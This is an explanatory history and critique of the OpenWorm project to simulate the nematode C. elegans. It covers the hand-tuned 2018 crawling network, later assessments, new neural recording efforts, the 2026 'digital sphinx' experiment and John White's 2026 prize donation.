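Larson explained the science more fully at an open day at the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, a neuroscience institute in London. The centre's report *OpenWorm* described the event in February 2018. Larson compared the project to aircraft design. Aerospace companies simulate around two million parts before they build a plane, and can bend the simulated plane's wings or fly it through wind. He wanted biologists to be able to do the same with an animal.

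The comparison explains the purpose of a simulation well, but it is misleading about the starting point. An aircraft company knows what its parts are made of because it chose them. OpenWorm had to work out the parts from the finished animal, and it had no measurements for most of them. Another paper called *OpenWorm* (Sarma, Lee and colleagues, 2018), a progress report with Larson as last author, found that electrical recordings existed for only a small minority of the worm's ion channels. For the rest, the group planned to build models from similar channels in other species.

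Larson was looking for a "sweet spot", a model with just enough biology to predict the worm's outward behaviour from the activity of its nerve cells, rather than one that predicted everything. This added a target to his 2013 realism graph. He told the audience that models with more biological accuracy than those used in the past were already giving better predictions. The project's published work does not go that far. *c302* (Gleeson, Lung and colleagues, 2018), which Larson co-wrote, stated that nobody had yet determined how detailed the model neurons must be to reproduce the worm's behaviour.

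He also showed a simulated worm crawling beside a real one. The simulated worm's muscle signals came from simulated neurons, unlike those of the wriggling body of 2013.

### How the simulated worm came to crawl

Two programs produced the crawl. The first, c302, builds a network from a chosen set of the worm's neurons. Users can also choose the level of detail, from simple units that add up inputs and fire to Hodgkin-Huxley neurons with many compartments. By default, c302 sets each connection's strength to a baseline value times the number of synapses, and treats GABA connections as inhibitory and the rest as excitatory, much as Busbice did. It then calculates each neuron's voltage and each muscle's calcium level. The second program, Sibernetic, turns the calcium levels into contractions and calculates how a soft body made of particles moves through gel or water.

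David Lung, a student at the Technical University of Vienna, built the crawling network and described the work in his 2018 thesis, also called *OpenWorm*. OpenWorm's model neurons fired in bursts, while many real worm neurons change voltage smoothly, so Lung first adjusted the neuron model, one value at a time, until its voltage changed smoothly too. He warned that the resulting values were "most likely unrealistic", because different sets of values can produce the same output. He used the same set for every neuron in the network.

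Next he needed the muscles to contract in sequence from head to tail. He started with the pair of AVB neurons, which are active when the worm crawls forwards, and the seven DB motor neurons, which excite the muscles along its back. He chose target times so that each DB neuron would first fire ten milliseconds after the one in front. He then ran a genetic algorithm, a kind of optimiser OpenWorm had long planned to use, to search for connection values that would produce those times.

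| Neuron | Target (ms) | First search (ms) | Second search (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DB1 | 115 | 139 | 116 |
| DB2 | 125 | 143 | 131 |
| DB3 | 135 | 144 | 135 |
| DB4 | 145 | 147 | 153 |
| DB5 | 155 | 146 | 155 |
| DB6 | 165 | 147 | 170 |
| DB7 | 175 | 145 | 167 |

In the first search, the algorithm could change every connection, and after 2,000 attempts the neurons still fired almost together. Lung thought it had probably got stuck in a local minimum, a solution that no small change improves although better ones exist. For the second search, he kept the connections to the muscles fixed and allowed 4,000 attempts. This nearly worked, but the last two neurons fired in the wrong order. A third search got the muscles firing at the right frequency but with irregular timing, and Lung began tuning the connections by hand.

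The final network had 39 neurons: the AVB pair, 18 motor neurons that excite muscles and 19 that inhibit them. To make it crawl, Lung added several things:

- He fed a constant current into the AVB neurons, in place of the cells that normally activate them.
- He injected pulses into the first motor neurons on the back and the belly, alternating every 400 milliseconds.
- He stimulated the head muscles directly, because the network did not include the neurons that control them.
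- He added connections between neighbouring motor neurons to imitate the worm's sense of its own bending, which helps to pass each bend along the body.
- He made some connections inhibitory that c302 would have made excitatory, and gave every connection the same weight.

A wave of muscle activity travelled from head to tail for five simulated seconds, and Sibernetic's worm crawled across a layer of agar. This was an advance for the software because the wave now passed through modelled neurons, whereas a sine-wave generator had previously driven the body.

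It is weak evidence about worms, though, because Lung put in most of what a biologist would want explained. He supplied the rhythm from outside the network, at one full cycle every 0.8 seconds, which is more than twice as fast as the average he cites for real worms crawling on agar. Where the rhythm comes from in real worms was an open research question. According to the programme for the Royal Society's *Connectome to behaviour*, a 2018 meeting that Larson helped to organise, Mei Zhen of the University of Toronto reported that the motor neurons for backward crawling produce their own rhythm. Lung had also selected and tuned for the head-to-tail order, so it was not a prediction.

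Lung also tried removing his assumptions one at a time. Without the added connections between neighbours, the wave stopped after the first motor neurons. When he replaced the equal weights with the connectome's synapse counts, some neurons received too much current and the pattern broke down. He had tuned the model for equal weights, so this does not show that the real counts are wrong, and he thought further tuning might fix it. Still, the model worm crawled only after he had set aside part of the wiring data that the project was meant to simulate.

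He wrote that different models of the same behaviour can be "equally valid" as long as so many values are unknown. He also suggested showing people a video of the simulated worm next to a real one, and counting the model as valid for the time being if they could not tell which was which. This test is much easier to pass than Harel's version, because the viewer sees only the behaviour that the modeller tuned.

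A fitted model can still be useful if it is treated as a source of hypotheses rather than an answer. Eduardo Izquierdo of Indiana University, who spoke at the same meeting, also used evolutionary algorithms to fill in unknown values, giving his model worms little or no instruction on how to move. He then analysed the many solutions for hypotheses that experimenters had not thought of. With only one hand-tuned network, researchers can't tell which features are necessary for crawling and which result only from the tuning.

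OpenWorm's papers of September 2018 were more modest than its demonstrations. Gleeson and colleagues described Lung's choices of which synapses were excitatory and which were inhibitory as preliminary assumptions, and the link to Sibernetic as "initial work". Sarma and colleagues wrote that people often asked when they could turn the simulation on. They replied that prototype code already existed, but that its level of detail was "inadequate for biological research". Information still flowed only from c302 to Sibernetic, so the simulated body could not affect the neurons, and the loop Larson had wanted to close since 2011 was still open. The group had also not finished the software for comparing the simulated worm's movement with recordings of real worms.

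### Tap withdrawal

The next goal Larson announced in London would require that loop. A worm crawling forwards starts crawling backwards when somebody taps the side of its dish. To reproduce this response, called tap withdrawal, the simulated worm would have to detect the tap with its sensory neurons, pass the signal through the neurons in between and switch its motor neurons from forward to backward crawling. Larson said that once the team had this working, it could start replacing its assumptions with biological data.

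The choice was sensible because biologists knew the circuit well and Wicks, Roehrig and Rankin had published a simulation of it in 1996, so OpenWorm's contribution would be to put it in a body. Sarma and colleagues still expected to need optimisation to fill in unknown values, which raises the same problem as Lung's crawl. But they planned to check the finished model against known mutants, which would be real evidence if they did no further tuning. Repeated taps would be a harder test, because a living worm responds less each time and a model whose connections never change would have difficulty reproducing that.

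## What the model still lacked, 2019 to 2026

In 2019 and 2020, Larson talked several times with Joseph Carlsmith, a research analyst at the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith was estimating how much computing power it would take to match a human brain, so he wanted to know which processes in a neuron a model could safely ignore. Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Stephen Larson, 2019-2020* summarizes Larson's main points in the organization's own words.

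According to these notes, nobody yet had a model that captured even 50% of the biological behaviour of the worm's nervous system. That figure had no stated method of measurement, and neither did the "20 to 30%" of 2015. Larson gave a better reason for the shortfall than he had in 2015, saying that researchers were only just becoming able to measure what the worm's nervous system does.

He also set a stricter standard for success. Even after retraining a small network to crawl backwards, its builder does not know whether it reverses as often as a real worm, or for the same reasons. OpenWorm therefore wanted to match events inside the simulated worm to measurements of the living nervous system. A model that reversed on cue would meet the project's tap-withdrawal goal but fail this standard if the wrong neurons were active.

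### Who has to prove what

Larson doubted that very simple neuron models, such as units that add up their inputs and fire, could account for the worm's behaviour. OpenWorm's strategy was to start with as much detail as seemed necessary, roughly a Hodgkin-Huxley model with some additions, and to reproduce the behaviour under many conditions before looking for parts to remove. A working model would set an upper limit on the detail required, which would partly answer the question Larson had raised with his graph in 2013. Until then, he thought, the burden of proof lay with anyone who claimed a simplification was safe.

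One of his reasons was that cells may store memories in their combinations of proteins. Another was that temperature and acidity affect neurons, and he had tried and failed to show that a model could leave them out. He also suspected that neuroscientists give too much weight to whatever they can measure, and that the successes of simple models come from problems that happen to suit them.

This caution suits Carlsmith's question, because an estimate that omits a necessary process will be too low. It is harder to apply to building a worm, where each added process brings more values to fit. Larson left open whether the detail would matter. When Carlsmith pointed out that small artificial networks can learn to run and wrestle in simulated bodies, Larson allowed that the worm's 302 neurons might not do much computing relevant to its behaviour.

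He also warned that when biologists remove a gene to find out what it does, other genes may compensate for the loss. This affects OpenWorm's plan to check its model against mutants. If the living mutant has compensated and the model cannot, the two will differ even if the model had the normal circuit right.

Larson was also reluctant to generalise from the retina, where simple models have done well, to the rest of the brain, because other regions have different cell types, circuits and functions. The same argument counts against his 2014 claim that lessons from a crawling worm apply to humans. Almost none of the worm's neurons produce the all-or-nothing spikes that most human neurons use, so the worm is an even weaker guide than the retina to how much detail a model of the human cortex needs.

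### The verdict of 2021

The next prominent assessment came from outside OpenWorm, in a 2021 LessWrong post titled *Whole Brain Emulation: No Progress on C. elegans After 10 Years*. The main title came from a review Jeff Kaufman had written ten years earlier. The post's writer, an enthusiast who had followed the subject, wanted to know why it had stalled. The post described OpenWorm as stuck in "development hell", noted that David Dalrymple's rival project had ended without a breakthrough, and repeated Kaufman's guess that whole brain emulation was probably hundreds of years away.

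The post's claim of "no progress" was wrong as a description of the software. It relied on Larson's 2015 percentage and did not mention the crawling network of 2018. The claim was closer to right about emulation, where it resembled what Larson had told Carlsmith. A commenter pointed out that the post also blurred the difference between simulating a typical worm and uploading a particular one.

Larson is not among the people who replied, but the author later added a link to a four-hour OpenWorm workshop that Larson had given in June 2021 for the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes brain emulation. Dalrymple replied that he had still not found a publication that combined recording the whole nervous system with stimulating single cells. He had written elsewhere that with $1 million to start, he would not have had to cancel his project when he did. Another commenter said there had been a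 very small amount of progress. A low-budget project at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory had simulated the worm using simple neurons that add up their inputs and fire, with connection strengths based on synapse counts. The simulated worm turned back when it bumped into walls, much as Timothy Busbice's robot had already done.

The author took these corrections well and added several updates within a week. Ten years without a working worm shows that the problem was harder than Dalrymple had expected in 2011. But hardly anyone paid for the necessary experiments during that decade, so the delay is weak evidence of how long they would take with proper funding.

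### Small stipends and slow computers

Claire L. Evans returned to the delay in March 2025 in a WIRED feature, *The Worm That No Computer Scientist Can Crack*. It attributed the delay to OpenWorm's reliance on volunteers, small budget and lack of data. Larson was nevertheless hopeful again.

According to OpenWorm's news page, students did much of the work, through Google Summer of Code or on small stipends paid partly from donations. One student updated the whole simulation package, and others converted electrical recordings of a sensory neuron called ASH into a standard format. The group also imported new models of two worm neurons, AWCon and RMD, that another team had built from the cells' ion currents, and it wrote software that lets c302 build a network from any of the published connectomes. It was also trying out language models as a way to constrain and check its simulations. All of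 this is useful to other researchers, and some of it replaces guesses with data, but a great many of the worm's neurons still lacked models as detailed as those of AWCon and RMD.

In February 2024, Larson was the guest on *OpenWorm*, an episode of the podcast Data Skeptic. He discussed how the team validates its simulation and finds the parameters that best capture the behaviour of real worms.

The clearest improvement was in speed. In February 2014 KPBS reported that about a second of movement had taken close to two days to compute. By 2025, five seconds took about ten hours, or two hours for each second, which is roughly 24 times faster. The first full-body video, from December 2013, took 72 hours for a third of a second, so the gain since then is about a hundredfold. Both comparisons are inexact because a programmer's script drove the muscles in the early videos, while simulated neurons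 drove them later.

A faster program solves the same equations with the same guessed values, so it doesn't make the model more like a real worm. But speed does limit what modellers can test. David Lung's search for connection strengths in 2018 used 4,000 attempts, which was practical because he scored the neurons without simulating the body. Simulating five seconds of crawling for each attempt at the 2025 rate would have taken 40,000 hours, or about four and a half years on one machine. OpenWorm has been looking at two-dimensional models of the worm's body to use alongside Sibernetic, which need far less computation.

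### Recording from living worms

By this time several groups were arguing that the missing data could be collected. Gal Haspel and colleagues proposed stimulating each of the worm's neurons and recording how the rest respond, which is close to what Dalrymple had set out to do in 2011. The worm's 302 neurons make 302 × 301 = 90,902 pairs of a stimulated neuron and a responding one. Each pair needs repeated trials, because a neuron's response can depend on what the worm is doing and what has just happened to it. No single worm would survive so much testing, so the experimenters would have to combine results from very many worms.

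Andrew Leifer's laboratory at Princeton has already done part of this. The team activated neurons in the worm's head with light and watched the others respond through calcium imaging, covering more than 10,000 pairs. They measured the strength, sign and timing of each effect, most of which the connectome leaves out. The results also differed from predictions based on anatomy, partly because some signals travel outside the synapses. Modellers therefore have good reason to distrust a network built from synapse counts alone, which is c302's default. The measurements still do not supply a value for every synapse, since a signal from one neuron may reach another through several cells in between.

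In *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience*, Boyden and Körding (2025) called for running several kinds of experiment on the same animal, then repeating this across many animals. Neurons with the same name vary from worm to worm, so a wiring diagram from one worm, channel properties from a second and activity from a third might not fit together in any real nervous system.

The 2025 essay in Asterisk came from a researcher with a similar programme, who had a stake in the answer. The researcher blamed missing data for OpenWorm's lack of substantial progress, and described microscopes that sweep a sheet of light through a living worm fast enough to follow its whole brain, using proteins that glow when calcium enters an active neuron. The plan was to record thousands of worms this way. The researcher hoped to use machine learning to find equations that explain the recordings, and to work out the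 strength of every connection from those equations. The model would still be fitted to data, but the data would be neural activity, so the worm's movement could be used to test it.

The essay also defined a good simulation as one that reproduces what the nervous system does and reliably predicts the future activity of a real one from the same starting conditions. If somebody pokes the simulated worm or shines a light on it, it should respond as the real worm would, and the simulation's errors should not grow with time. This is a much harder test than comparing videos of the real and simulated worms crawling.

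The last condition may be too strict. Larson had told Carlsmith that gap junctions can push a network close to chaos, where tiny initial differences grow into large ones. If the worm's nervous system behaves like that, even a correct model's behavior would diverge from that of any particular worm. A fairer test would require exact prediction only for the first moments. Over longer periods, it would compare the model's typical behavior with that of many worms, for example how often it reverses after a given stimulus.

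A partial model can still be informative. Philip Shiu's model of the fruit fly brain, built from the fly's connectome with very simple neurons, correctly predicted that activating the cells that taste sugar would activate the ones that extend the fly's mouthparts. Researchers have since used it to predict activity in grooming and movement. The essay did not count it as a simulation, and Shiu has been clear about how simplified it is. But its testable predictions are some evidence against Larson's presumption in favour of detail. He could fairly answer that simple models do well on problems like these.

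In 2024, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Peking University produced the most ambitious recent model of the worm, which joined its brain, body and surroundings. A former worm researcher complained in a blog post, *The biggest mystery in neuroscience, according to me* (2025), that the model covers only 136 of the 302 neurons, can only zigzag forwards and does not learn.

### A worm's brain in a fly's body

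In 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly's brain and released a video of the brain controlling a simulated fly. Two weeks later, a group of neuroscientists responded with a simulated fly controlled by the connectome of *C. elegans*, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*.

The group, at the University of Washington, described the experiment in *The digital sphinx* (2026), which the journal eLife published with three reviews. It had three parts:

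- a network based on the worm's connectome, whose values stayed fixed throughout
- a trainable artificial network that turned the fly's sensations into input for the worm's neurons, and the worm neurons' activity into commands for the fly's legs
- a detailed mechanical model of a fruit fly in a physics simulator.

The researchers trained the artificial network by reinforcement learning, adjusting it by trial and error to increase a reward for reproducing the leg movements of walking flies. The simulated fly learned to walk convincingly, although worms have no legs and their wiring presumably contains no instructions for walking on six.

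The paper attributed all the learning to the artificial network. Almost any fixed network can supply a rich enough mixture of signals, and a trained network can learn to turn that mixture into steps. The researchers suggested that a randomly connected network would have done as well as the worm's, which is plausible, but they did not test it. The first reviewer asked them to substitute a random network, or shuffle the worm's connections, and see whether the fly still walked. Busbice's 2014 robot experiment lacked the same control.

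The other two reviewers were less sure that the worm's brain contributed nothing. Crawling and walking are both rhythmic, so the training may have made use of a real rhythm in the worm's circuits. The third reviewer suspected that a worm's connectome would be harder to train for a task such as visual navigation. If so, the sphinx is mainly a warning about judging models by rhythmic movement, the kind of movement OpenWorm has demonstrated.

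Unlike the sphinx, OpenWorm's crawling worm has no trained network between its neurons and its muscles. But the first reviewer argued that the warning applies to any model with many adjustable values, however its builders adjust them, including a network tuned by hand until it crawls. The same reviewer said that imitating a short stretch of movement may be easy, and criticised the paper for citing only two of the many earlier models of *C. elegans*.

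The third reviewer also asked how the authors could have recognised a meaningless model if they had not deliberately built one. If they had used a fly's connectome and connected the senses correctly, the fly would have walked and the result would have looked like a success. One check would be to shuffle the connections. Another is the standard Larson described to Carlsmith, comparing activity inside the model with recordings from the living animal. That comparison was hard to make for a worm in 2019, but experiments like Leifer's are making it practical.

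### Whether it would be alive

Journalists often asked Larson whether a good enough simulation would be alive, and his answers were consistent and rather guarded. In 2013 he told The Atlantic, in an article that Portside reposted, that he preferred "a more functional perspective" to a yes or no, and that living systems are those that sustain themselves. He added that the project was not aiming for any set amount of "aliveness". When KPBS asked him in 2014, he didn't take a side and called it a philosophical question that could be very controversial. A 2017 TED article repeated his 2013 view in the journalist's words. If being alive means sustaining oneself, the existing model is clearly not alive. It has no digestion, does not need to eat, and keeps moving for as long as somebody runs the program. A model could crawl faithfully and pass every test of its nervous system without meeting this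 definition.

### John White's gift

On 1 May 2026 Larson told the project's mailing list that John White, who had led the mapping of the worm's connectome, had won a share of that year's Wiley Prize in Biomedical Sciences and donated his share to the OpenWorm Foundation. The other winners were Gerald Rubin, Mala Murthy and Sebastian Seung. Seung thought that honouring all four recognised a long history that started with the worm, according to Mercer Times' *Murthy and Seung awarded Wiley Prize for breakthroughs in mapping neural circuits*.

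In *John White donates his Wiley Prize share to OpenWorm*, Larson (2026) described the donation as the largest single gift the project had ever received but did not give the amount. According to Larson, White believed the data now available worldwide might well put OpenWorm's founding goal within reach.

OpenWorm will use the money to add newer connectome data to its Worm Browser, the online anatomy viewer that dates from the project's first year, and to help students travel to conferences to present work related to the project.
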